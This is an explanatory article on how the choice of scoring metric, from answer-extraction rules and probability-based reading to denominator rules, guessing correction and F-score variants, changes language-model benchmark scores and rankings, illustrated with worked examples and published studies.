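# How the Choice of Metric Changes What a Language-Model Score Means, and When Scores Can Be Compared

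## What goes into a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks and a procedure for scoring the answers. Developers and outside testers run large language models (the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text and produce more text) on benchmarks to find out what the models can do. They usually publish the result as one number, such as 88% on a set of school arithmetic problems. The metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into that number. There is nearly always more than one reasonable choice of metric, and the same outputs can score high under one and low under another. Sometimes changing the metric reverses the ranking of two models.

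### From one item to a number

An item is one question or task in a benchmark. This example is invented in the style of GSM8K, a benchmark whose test set has 1,319 grade-school maths problems: "A pen costs $3. Mia buys six pens and pays with a $20 note. How much change does she get?" Each item has a reference answer, which the benchmark's authors consider correct; for this item it is 2.

The model usually receives the question in a prompt that includes other text, such as an instruction about the form of the answer or a few solved examples. Suppose the model responds, "Six pens cost 6 × 3 = 18 dollars. 20 − 18 = 2, so Mia gets $2 back, and the pens took 90% of her money." The answer, $2, is correct, but a computer first has to find it in the text, a step called extraction. A rule that takes the last number in the text returns 90, while a rule that takes the number after the last equals sign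 returns 2. A rule that accepts only a number placed after a special marker, which the prompt may have asked for, returns nothing.

The next step is grading. Under exact match, an answer earns full credit if it is identical to the reference answer and no credit otherwise. "$2" and "2.00" therefore don't match "2" unless the software removes the dollar sign and the ".00" before comparing. The last step is to aggregate the grades for all the items, normally by taking a plain average for GSM8K. A model that gets 1,159 of 1,319 items right scores 1,159 / 1,319 = 87.87%. A score is thus the result of running one model and measuring it by one metric.

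The harness is the software that prompts the model, reads its answers and computes the score. It is easy to confuse with the benchmark, since people tend to name only the benchmark when they report a score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a project to collect scores in one common format, gives an older example. Testers had reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, because they used different harnesses. The project also records whether higher or lower is better for each score, since 0.31 is a decent result if the metric measures how toxic a model's text is, but a poor one if it measures the share of programming tasks solved.

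People use these words differently. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, uses "evaluation" for what many others call a benchmark. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 request for comments from the US standards agency, invites suggestions on which terms the field should standardise.

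### The chain as a formula

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, write the whole procedure as a chain of functions, each working on the result of the one inside it:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

It reads from the inside out. S(m), at the end of the chain, is the score of model m.

| Letter | Stage | What happens to the pen item |
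|---|---|---|
| D | Dataset | The authors write the question and the reference answer, 2 |
| P | Prompt specification | The harness adds instructions and perhaps solved examples |
| I | Inference | The model m runs on the prompt and produces its text |
| E | Extraction and scoring | The harness picks out an answer and grades it |
| A | Aggregation | The harness combines this grade with the other 1,318 |

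The metric is E and A together, while D, P and I make up the test setup. In everyday use "metric" often means only the final formula, such as accuracy, but extraction belongs with it because everything in E and A happens after the model has finished, so a tester can redo it without rerunning the model. NAAIMES makes much the same distinction between evaluating outputs and generating them. Its guide recommends that testers always judge all models' outputs by the same criteria. It allows more flexibility in how the outputs are generated, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do.

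A flaw in the test setup can make a score misleading even if the metric is sound. At stage D, the reference answer may be wrong. Berriche and colleagues found an item that asks for the total length of an internet data packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of content. The correct answer, 52, is one of the options, but the reference answer is 60, so a model that chooses 52 is marked wrong.

At stage I, the problem may be a setting. Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a harness normally caps the number of tokens in an output. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on GSM8K with different caps and changed nothing else. The model scored 0.08% with a cap of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024. The low score mainly reflects the cap, because eight tokens are too few to work out an answer.

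### Two ways to read an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A tester can therefore let the model write and extract an answer from the text, or skip the writing and read the answer from the probabilities.

Suppose a model is given a multiple-choice question with options A to D, and after the prompt it gives probability 0.10 to the token "A", 0.30 to "B", 0.15 to "C" and 0.05 to "D". The remaining 0.40 goes to other tokens, most of it to "The". Probability scoring compares only the four letters, so the model's answer is B. If the model writes freely and the software always takes the most probable token, the text begins with "The", and the model may arrive at C after a few sentences of working. Open Evals,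 a team at the AI company Hugging Face that publishes a guidebook on testing models, points out that probability scoring can favour models that would have given an answer outside the options if left to write freely.

When an option is longer than one token, the harness multiplies the probabilities of its tokens or, which comes to the same thing, adds their logarithms:

log P(answer | prompt) = log p(t₁ | prompt) + log p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) + …

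Each additional token can only lower the sum of log-probabilities, so long options start at a disadvantage. Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.30, and another is three tokens with probability 0.6 each. Their total probabilities are 0.30 and 0.216, so the short option wins. Many harnesses correct for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens. That gives −1.20 for the short option and −0.51 for the long one, so the long option wins even though the model's probabilities are the same.

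The effect of scoring probabilities instead of written text seems to depend on the model and on whether the prompt suits the method. Verma tested one model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, on 1,000 MMLU items. When the model wrote its answers, it scored 77.2% with no solved examples in the prompt and 75.2% with five. A conventional probability method, also with five examples, gave 75.8%. Verma then used a chat template, the formatting that marks turns in a conversation, and read the letter probabilities at the first position of the reply. The score fell to 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With that template the model did not reliably put its letter first, so the harness was reading probabilities in the wrong place. A similar comparison on two other models gave gaps of 12.6 and 1.6 percentage points, and Verma did not establish why they differ so much.

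Testers do not always have the choice, because most models offered over the internet return text without probabilities, according to Open Evals. The choice also blurs the line between metric and test setup a little. Berriche and colleagues file it under A, but it also involves I, because nobody can recover the probabilities later from stored text.

### Re-scoring and fresh runs

A tester can measure how a metric affects a score by re-scoring, which means storing a model's outputs and applying a different metric to them. D, P, I and the outputs stay the same, so any change in the score comes from E or A.

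Verma did this with Qwen3-8B's outputs on GSM8K, changing only the extraction rule. Taking the last number in each response gave 1,192 correct items, or 90.37%. Accepting only a number after the benchmark's answer marker gave 1,159, or 87.87%. Searching first for phrases such as "answer is" or for a closing equals sign, and taking the last number only if neither was found, gave 720, or 54.59%, because this looser rule often picked up a number from the middle of the working. Scores for the same responses therefore differed by almost 36 percentage points. The last-number rule is not the right one in general (it fails on Mia's pens), and Verma does not suggest that it is.

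Re-scoring can also expose a fault in the harness that looks like a weakness of the model. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), the harness found no readable answer in 97.99% of the Korean responses of one small model, Gemma-3-4B-It, against 13.33% of its English ones, and it counted those failures as wrong answers. The researchers took the gap as a sign that the model's command of Korean was at least partly to blame. That may be so, but after they improved the extraction procedure for Korean, the failure rate dropped below 15% for every model they tested, which suggests that the harness caused most of Gemma's Korean failures.

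Running the model again to compute a new metric produces new outputs, so the score reflects both the change of metric and the change in the texts, and the two effects can't be separated from the scores alone. Some of the variation in outputs is deliberate, since software often picks tokens partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero turns this off, so that the most probable token is always chosen. The outputs can still differ. A likely reason is that the hardware adds numbers in a different order when it handles a different number of requests at once, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen, and with it the rest of the text.

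Verma measured how much a software change affects a model's output at temperature zero. When Qwen3-8B ran again on the same software, its text differed on fewer than 1% of prompts. When Verma replaced one component with another that does the same calculation, the text differed on 55% of 256 GSM8K prompts. Under the same metric, accuracy was 90.2% with one component and 92.6% with the other. Someone who changed the extraction rule at the same time could easily have attributed that 2.4-point difference to the rule.

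If a prompt tells the model how its answers will earn or lose points, the model may answer differently. Re-scoring outputs generated without that instruction cannot show this effect. Measuring it requires a new run, even though that adds noise.

### Level and ranking

People use scores to judge how good models are and to rank them. Someone deciding whether a model can process invoices unattended needs to know the level of its score, because 99% and 80% lead to different decisions, whatever other models score. Someone choosing among five models mostly needs the ranking. Changing the metric can affect either the level or the ranking without affecting the other.

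Suppose model 1 leads model 2 by g points under the old metric, and the new metric changes their scores by c₁ and c₂ respectively. The new lead is g + c₁ − c₂, so model 1 stays ahead unless c₂ exceeds c₁ by at least g. For example, a stricter metric that lowers every model's score by 30 points does not change their ranking.

Berriche and colleagues re-scored stored outputs on RedSage-Bench, a multiple-choice benchmark of cybersecurity knowledge, under three rules that come with it. Exact match requires the whole output to equal the reference answer. Prefix match requires only the beginning to agree, so a correct letter followed by an explanation still counts. Pattern search looks for an answer letter in the text. Four of the ten models, with scores in per cent:

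| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Pattern search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 91.0 |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| Gemma-4 | 2.1 | 45.6 | 45.7 |

Switching from exact match to prefix match raises Llama-3.3's score by 24.5 points and Gemma-4's by 43.5, but Llama-3.3 still leads by about 40 points, down from 59.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each change by less than one point, which is enough to turn a 0.2-point lead for GPT-5.4 into a 0.6-point lead for Sonnet. When the gap is that small, which model is better depends on the scoring rule. Gemma-4's outputs earn over 45% when the rule allows a few words after the answer letter but only 2.1% under exact match, and a reader who saw only the lower score would conclude that the model knows almost nothing about cybersecurity.

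## How accuracy is counted

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items, so a model that gets 60 of 100 items right has an accuracy of 60%. The number of correct answers depends on how the harness identifies the model's answer to each item, and there are several ways to do this for multiple-choice questions. The harness also needs a rule for whether responses in which it finds no answer count toward the number of items.

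### Reading the answer from probabilities

Letter scoring counts the most probable option letter as the model's answer. One weakness of this method is that models tend to favour particular letters. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026), an audit of eight benchmarks that combine images and text, found an extreme case. On a medical benchmark, the open model Llama-3.2-11B-Vision gave "A" the highest probability on 459 of 600 items, although "A" was correct only 29% of the time.

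A harness can instead compare the probabilities of the full answers, such as "via protein transporters called GLUT4". Some harnesses list all the options in the prompt first. Others leave them out and measure how probable each answer is as a continuation of the question alone, a method called cloze scoring. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) ranked 11 models on MMLU, and Yi-6b placed third under letter scoring but seventh or eighth under cloze scoring.

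Dividing an answer's total log-probability by its number of tokens offsets the lower totals that long answers tend to get, but models split text into tokens differently, so the same answer can have more tokens for one model than for another. Dividing by the number of characters (or bytes, which are the same thing for plain English letters) avoids this problem. A further correction subtracts the answer's log-probability when a neutral prompt such as "Answer:" replaces the question. This offsets the high probability that a model gives to common phrases whatever the question. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) defines all of these methods.

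Suppose an item has the options "osmosis" and "photosynthesis", and a model gives them total log-probabilities of −2.0 and −3.6. Without the question, the totals are −9.0 and −8.0.

| Rule | osmosis | photosynthesis | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain total | −2.0 | −3.6 | osmosis |
| Per token, if the words have 2 and 3 tokens | −1.00 | −1.20 | osmosis |
| Per token, if they have 2 and 4 tokens | −1.00 | −0.90 | photosynthesis |
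| Per character (7 and 14) | −0.29 | −0.26 | photosynthesis |
| Total minus total without the question | 7.0 | 4.4 | osmosis |

No single length correction works best on every benchmark. In *Beyond Metrics*, Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024) tested four models with the same prompts under letter scoring and three versions of full-answer scoring. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending to a scenario, dividing each ending's total by its number of characters raised Llama2-70B's accuracy from 64.8% to 83.8%, because the plain totals had favoured short endings. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the same correction seemed to introduce a length bias, and the model's accuracy fell from 50.8% to 47.0%.

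Their results for two models on OpenBookQA, a science benchmark of 500 items, were as follows, in per cent:

| Reading rule | Mistral-7B | Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable letter | 64.6 | 61.2 |
| Full answer, plain total | 54.0 | 65.4 |
| Full answer, per token | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| Full answer, per character | 57.0 | 60.6 |

Pimentel and colleagues' own figures show Mistral ahead under letter scoring, which contradicts their statement that Llama2-70B came out ahead on every benchmark under every method. Mistral's lead is 17 questions and could be luck. Its 11.4-point deficit under plain totals is much harder to explain as luck.

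### The MMLU dispute of 2023

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, noticed that LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in the paper that introduced them. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company's staff tracked down the cause. Three groups had written software to score models on the same MMLU questions, and each read the answers differently:

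- The original code, from the University of California, Berkeley, took the most probable of the four letters.
- HELM, from Stanford University, had the model generate its answer and compared the text with the correct letter. If the most probable token was some unrelated word, the answer was wrong.
- The LM Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the full answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it. The leaderboard used this one.

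The staff ran eight models through all three, with five solved examples in each prompt. The scores, in per cent:

| Model | HELM | EleutherAI harness | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7 | 48.8 | 63.6 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.3 | 45.7 | 58.4 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 55.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.1 | 37.7 | 47.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 33.9 | 34.2 | 35.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.8 | 35.0 | 25.4 |
| RedPajama-7B | 27.5 | 34.0 | 26.9 |
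| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6 | 33.3 | 26.2 |

LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by 6.6 points under HELM and 7.8 under the original code, but trailed it by 3.9 under the EleutherAI harness. The harness's full-answer scoring also narrowed the spread of scores across all the models. It lowered the strongest model's score by almost 15 points and raised the scores of the three weakest by about seven points or more each. Hugging Face pointed out that someone who trained a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B, scored it at 48.8% with the harness and compared that with the published figure would have concluded that the training had gone badly wrong.

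The prompts also differed slightly (for example, only the harness put the word "Choices:" before the options), so the reading rule was probably the main cause but may not be the only one. Biderman and colleagues later kept the MMLU prompt fixed and switched only from scoring letters to scoring answer texts. Mistral-7B dropped from 58.6% to 48.3%, while Falcon-7B rose from 25.4% to 29.1%, so the stronger model again lost points and the weaker one gained them.

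Contributors to the EleutherAI harness then rewrote its MMLU scoring to match the original code. Hugging Face kept using the harness and began rerunning every model on the leaderboard with the new version.

### Reading the answer from generated text

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the answer letter comes at the end of a long text, or the answer isn't a single letter at all. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) show how badly extracting the answer can then go wrong. They tested 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on five benchmarks, using five differently worded prompts and 500 items for each combination. Their main results cover five of these models, all trained to follow instructions.

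On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the five models averaged between 70.5% and 89.7% with four of the prompts. With the fifth, which asked them to think step by step and put the letter on the last line, accuracy fell to between 9.8% and 19.8%. The harness gave credit only if the response or its last line began with the correct letter, but the responses usually began with words such as "The" or "Let" and gave the letter within a sentence.

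Karmakar and Chatterjee tried two repairs on the stored responses. The first searched the text for phrases such as "Final answer: B" and, failing that, for a letter standing alone near the end. The second added the words "Final answer:" to the stored text and had the model produce one more token, which could only be A, B, C or D. Accuracy on the step-by-step prompt, in per cent:

| Model | Strict rule | Search | One forced letter |
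|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 18.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 19.8 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.8 | 74.8 | 76.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.4 | 71.0 | 89.6 |

The repairs raised accuracy by 61 and 67 points on average. They also changed the rank of Qwen-2.5-7B, which came fourth under the strict rule, last under the search (by a single item) and first with the forced letter. Some of its responses degenerated into repeated letters or hit the length cap, which caused errors in the search. The forced letter requires a short new run of the model, so only the search strictly re-scores existing responses.

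Karmakar and Chatterjee describe the strict rule as a defect in their own harness and do not suggest that it is standard practice. Their audit covers only small models and English-language benchmarks, so it gives little evidence of how large the effect would be for larger models. They also report a 47.1-point drop for Llama-3.2-3B on AG News, a test of sorting news stories by topic, but this came from moving the instruction to a different place in the prompt, not from the metric.

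A harness can extract an answer from every response and still get the wrong one. Hasan and Lwowski ran a reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on MMAD, a benchmark about spotting defects in industrial products. The model's reasoning repeated the list of options before reaching a conclusion. Its accuracy was 78.4% when the last letter in each response was counted as the answer, and 68.9% when the first was. Of MMAD's 13 scoring scripts, 11 take the last letter and 2 take the first.

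### Which reading is fairest

One view is that testers should use the scoring rule that gives models the highest average score, since it brings out most of what they can do. Hugging Face considered this in 2023 and thought this criterion would favour letter scoring. It also noted that letter scoring may help weak models too much, because limiting the model to four possible answers is a kind of hint.

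Hugging Face's own scores don't give either side much support. The highest-average principle barely separates HELM from the original code, since their averages over the eight models are 42.6% and 42.3%. The objection also looks weak. The two differ mainly in whether a token other than the four letters can win, and allowing only the letters raised GPT-NeoX-20B's score by just 0.6 points and lowered the scores of RedPajama-7B and Falcon-7B. The five solved examples had presumably taught even weak models to reply with a letter, so the restriction might help more without them. Full-answer scoring was the rule that clearly helped weak models in these figures.

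It is also hard to find one scoring rule that gives every model its highest score. Biderman and colleagues compared cloze and letter scoring on ARC-Challenge. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with cloze and 72.4% with letters, whereas Falcon-7B scored 40.2% with cloze and 25.9% with letters, about what guessing would give. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, therefore allows both. Small models that have only learned to continue text can take the cloze form, and larger ones the normal multiple-choice form. This lets researchers see what a small model has learned before it can handle lettered options, but two models' scores may then come from different tasks.

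Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested 95 models on ten benchmarks in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*. They turned each answer option into a statement and checked whether the model gave the true statement the highest probability. Small models often did better on this test than when they had to answer the question, while large models did much better when answering. Ordinary option scoring, with the question and options in the prompt, followed the same trend as written answers. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that these methods measure related but different properties and that testers should not treat them as interchangeable.

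*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of university-level maths, uses probability scoring because it needs no extraction and does not depend on how the software picks tokens. But someone choosing a model for a product usually cares about what the model writes, because users never see a correct answer that shows up only in the probabilities. Generated text is the better basis for that choice, provided that the tester has checked the extraction rule on a sample of real responses.

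### The denominator

Suppose two models take a test of 100 items and the harness can't read some of their responses.

| | Correct | Wrong | Unreadable | Correct / all items | Correct / readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Model Y | 63 | 35 | 2 | 63.0% | 64.3% |

Model Y wins if unreadable responses count as wrong, and model X wins if the tester leaves them out. The two figures are linked:

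accuracy over all items = accuracy over readable answers × share of readable answers

The denominator rule determines whether refusals and unreadable answers count as wrong or are left out, and benchmarks differ on it. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts both as wrong, partly because a model could otherwise raise its accuracy by declining hard items. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy, leaves out unreadable replies but reports the difference this makes. Counting them as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score of 82.2% by 1.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's score of 74.3% by 0.6 points. Only three replies in total cause these changes, and they have this much effect because each score rests on fewer than 140 items.

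The rule for handling unreadable responses hardly matters when there are few of them. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes them, but only 71 of its 102,048 responses were unreadable. When there are many, either rule can distort the score. Excluding them inflates a model's score if its responses tend to be unreadable on hard items. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a test of models that imitate survey respondents, therefore reports its results both ways.

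Counting unreadable responses as wrong can make an improvement in format look like an improvement in knowledge. In *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed language, the harness could read only 49.2% of Gemma-4-E4B's uncompressed responses to science and maths questions from MMLU. Compression raised that share by 38.7 points, so some of the apparent gain in accuracy came from responses being easier for the harness to read. The study does not report gains where the harness could read less than 95% of the uncompressed responses.

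The number of readable answers also depends on how permissive the harness's extraction rule is. In *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), a permissive rule extracted "answers" from responses that stated none. This happened with 10.0% of one model's outputs and 4.2% of the outputs from a version with further training, so the rule affected the two versions unequally.

Some harnesses supply an answer themselves when they find none in the response. Hasan and Lwowski found this in six of the eight benchmarks they audited. Depending on the benchmark, the software picks an option at random, assumes "yes", or chooses the option whose spelling is closest to the response. On MMAD, a model asked whether a part was defective replied, "The object is a nail." The closest-spelling rule turned this into "Yes", which happened to be correct.

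In a re-scoring of stored MMAD outputs from five small open models, Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision 74.1% under the closest-spelling rule, but 44.4% and 52.2% when unreadable responses counted as wrong. The other three models always gave a clear letter, so their scores did not change. Human readers checked 110 of the unreadable responses and found that the model had committed to an option in only 23% of them, yet the closest-spelling rule had marked 72% as correct. Counting them all as wrong was also too harsh, since 17% gave the correct answer in words. Changing only this rule did not reliably reorder the models on any benchmark.

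When a benchmark has parts of unequal size, accuracy also depends on how the parts are averaged. If a model gets 90% of 100 law items and 50% of 900 history items, its accuracy is 54% over all items but 70% as the average of the two subjects. The original MMLU evaluation averaged over items rather than over the benchmark's 57 subjects.

### What 40% means

A model that guesses at random gets about half of two-option items right and a quarter of four-option items. An accuracy of 40% is therefore worse than guessing on a two-option test but better than guessing on a four-option test. If the model has to write a free-text answer, guessing is almost never right, so 40% may be a good result.

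Correction for guessing puts such scores on a common scale. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share K of the items and guesses evenly among k options on the rest. Its expected accuracy A is then

A = K + (1 − K)/k

Solving for K gives

K = (A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

| Options per item | Accuracy from guessing | 40% after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | −20% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 33.3% |
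| Free text | about 0% | 40% |

If the model answers every item, subtracting 1/(k − 1) of a point for each wrong answer gives the same result. For example, 40 right and 60 wrong answers on four-option items give 40 − 60/3 = 20 points out of 100. In the MMLU dispute, GPT-NeoX-20B's corrected score is 1.6%, barely above chance, under the original code and 11.1% under the EleutherAI harness.

The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea, which is often false. A model that can always rule out two of four options and guesses between the other two scores 50% on average, which the formula converts to 33.3%, as if the model knew a third of the answers and had no idea about the rest. Models also don't guess evenly among the options. A model that always chooses A on a test where A is correct 35% of the time gets a corrected score of 13.3% without knowing any answers. A score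 far below the guessing level usually indicates a fault in the scoring. For example, the strict rule in Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit put all five models below 25%.

On a single benchmark with a fixed number of options, correcting for guessing widens the gaps between models but keeps their order, as long as every model answers every item. The order can change in an average over several benchmarks, because the correction multiplies gaps by 2 on two-option items but by only 4/3 on four-option items. Suppose model 1 scores 80% on a two-option benchmark and 50% on a four-option one, and model 2 scores 70% and 62%. Model 2 has the higher plain average, 66% to 65%, but after correction model 1 leads, 46.7% to 44.7%.

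## F-scores and the balance between missed cases and false alarms

Accuracy counts every item equally, which can mislead when a model has to find a few cases among many. Suppose a platform tests two models on 1,000 comments, of which 50 are harmful. Model A flags nothing, so it is useless for moderation, but it is right about the 950 harmless comments and its accuracy is 95%. Model B flags 100 comments, of which 40 are harmful. It is right about 930 comments, so its accuracy is lower, at 93%.

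With harmful comments as the "positive" class, model B's outputs fall into four groups:

| | Harmful (50) | Harmless (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (100) | 40 true positives (TP) | 60 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged (900) | 10 false negatives (FN) | 890 true negatives (TN) |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful comments that the model flags. F1 combines the two:

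precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 40/100 = 0.40

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 40/50 = 0.80

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 80/150 = 0.53

Model A has no true positives, so its F1 is 0 and the ranking reverses.

The F-score comes from document search. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, traces it to a textbook by C. J. van Rijsbergen and credits text-processing competitions with making it popular. Testers now also use the formula for other purposes, such as comparing the words in two answers or, in the SimpleQA benchmark, accounting for questions that a model declines to answer.

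Real models can also rank differently on accuracy and F1. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested Jev, a model that reads instructions as a language model does but returns a choice from a fixed list instead of text. On 14,046 tweets from OLID, a dataset of offensive language, Jev had an accuracy of 74.4% and an F1 of 66.1%. One version of Detoxify, a family of specialised toxicity classifiers, had higher accuracy (81.0%) but a slightly lower F1 (65.7%).

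The two scores together reveal roughly what happened, because of a relation that Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F*, derive from the definition:

TP / (FP + FN) = F1 / (2 × (1 − F1))

Accuracy gives the total number of errors, and the F1 formula then gives the number of true positives. Jev caught about 950 more offensive tweets than Detoxify and raised about 1,900 more false alarms. Jev and Laya had almost the same accuracy on a second dataset, HateXplain (59.8% and 59.6%), but their F1 scores were 65.5% and 11.3%. By the same calculation, Jev caught about 5,400 offensive posts and Laya about 360.

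### The harmonic mean and beta

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. As Hand and colleagues note, a harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of the two values and is zero if either is zero. A model therefore can't get a good F1 on a rare class by maximising recall alone. A model that flags all 1,000 comments has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05. Their ordinary average is 0.525, not far below model B's 0.60, but its F1 is only 0.095, compared with 0.53 for B.

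Powers also describes F1 as the number of comments that are both harmful and flagged, divided by the average size of the harmful group and the flagged group. For model B, that is 40 / 75.

F1 treats precision and recall symmetrically, but a missed threat may matter more than a false alarm. The more general F-beta has a weight, β, for recall:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

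= (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

In the second line, each missed case weighs β² times as much as a false alarm. A missed case therefore counts as much as four false alarms when β = 2, and a quarter as much as one false alarm when β = 0.5. Suppose model C flags only 25 comments, 20 of them harmful. Its precision is 0.80 and its recall is 0.40. Model B has the same two values reversed, so both models have an F1 of 0.53. F2 is 0.67 for B and 0.44 for C, while F0.5 is 0.44 for B and 0.67 for C.

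F1 weights precision and recall equally, but the same gain raises F1 more when it comes in the lower of the two. For model B, one extra point of precision adds about four times as much to F1 as one extra point of recall.

The choice of β can decide which of two current models looks better. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested hate-speech detection on four datasets. On their version of HateXplain, which separates hateful posts from all others, GPT-5.6 Luna had a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.49, while GPT-6 Sol had 0.78 and 0.64. Sol therefore has the higher F1, 0.70 to 0.64, but Luna has the higher F2, 0.79 to 0.75. Luna scores higher when β is above about 1.5. A platform that has people review every flag might reasonably prefer Luna, while one that deletes flagged posts automatically would probably want Sol.

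### Five numbers called F1

The F1 of 0.53 is for the harmful class. A tester can also treat "harmless" as the positive class, which gives model B a precision of 890/900, a recall of 890/950 and an F1 of 0.96. There are several ways to combine the two classes, and a table might label any of the results "F1":

| Version | How to compute it for model B | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful class only | 80 / 150 | 0 | 0.53 |
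| Macro F1, as the mean of the class F1s | (0.533 + 0.962) / 2 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Macro F1, as the F1 of averages | Harmonic mean of average precision (0.694) and average recall (0.868) | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Micro F1 | Add up the counts for both classes, then compute F1 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.05 × 0.533 + 0.95 × 0.962 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Micro F1 counts every mistake as a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other. Model B therefore has 930 true positives, 70 false positives and 70 false negatives, and its micro F1 is 1,860 / 2,000 = 0.93. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, proves that micro F1 always equals accuracy when each item has one correct class and the model picks one. Model A therefore scores higher than model B on micro F1, as it does on accuracy. On weighted F1, model B leads by only 1.5 points, because the harmless class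 has 95% of the weight. Opitz also shows that an extra error can raise weighted F1, and finds no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy.

Researchers also disagree about what "micro F1" means. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives "micro average F1" as another name for the single-class score, which is 0.53 for model B. As Opitz uses the term, model B's micro F1 is 0.93.

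"Macro F1" is ambiguous too, since it can mean either of two formulas. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that the F1 of averages is never lower than the mean of the class F1s. With two classes, whose precision and recall are P₁, R₁ and P₂, R₂, their result for the gap reduces to:

gap = (P₁R₂ − P₂R₁)² / ((P₁ + R₁)(P₂ + R₂)(P₁ + R₁ + P₂ + R₂))

The numerator is a square, so the gap can't be negative. It is zero if precision equals recall in both classes, and it grows when one class has high precision and low recall while the other has the reverse. For model B, the gap is 0.024.

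The gap between the mean of the class F1s and the F1 of averages can get arbitrarily close to 0.5. In one of Opitz and Burst's examples, a classifier correctly labels only 200 of 10,200 items, and nearly all its errors mislabel one class as the other. Each class has an F1 of 0.02, so the mean is 0.02, but the F1 of averages is 0.50. The two formulas can also rank classifiers differently. In another example, shifting a classifier's predictions towards one class raises the F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the mean of the class F1s from 0.49 to 0.48. Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of the class F1s and ask researchers at least to state which formula they used.

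Opitz examined 42 papers describing classification contests at SemEval, an annual language-processing event, and found a formula for the metric in only 23.8% of them. One team reported that it had developed its system without knowing that the organisers used a different formula for macro F1.

With many classes, micro F1 mostly reflects performance on common classes, while macro F1 gives rare classes equal weight. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin et al., 2025) compared systems that assign diagnosis codes to hospital notes. Micro F1 differs from accuracy here because a note can have several codes. PLM-ICD, an older classifier trained on notes from the same intensive care unit as the test notes, had a micro F1 of 0.48, against 0.43 for a system built on a large language model. The language-model system had the higher macro F1, 0.28 against 0.25. PLM-ICD had learned which codes were frequent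 in that unit and did better on those, while the other system did better on rare ones.

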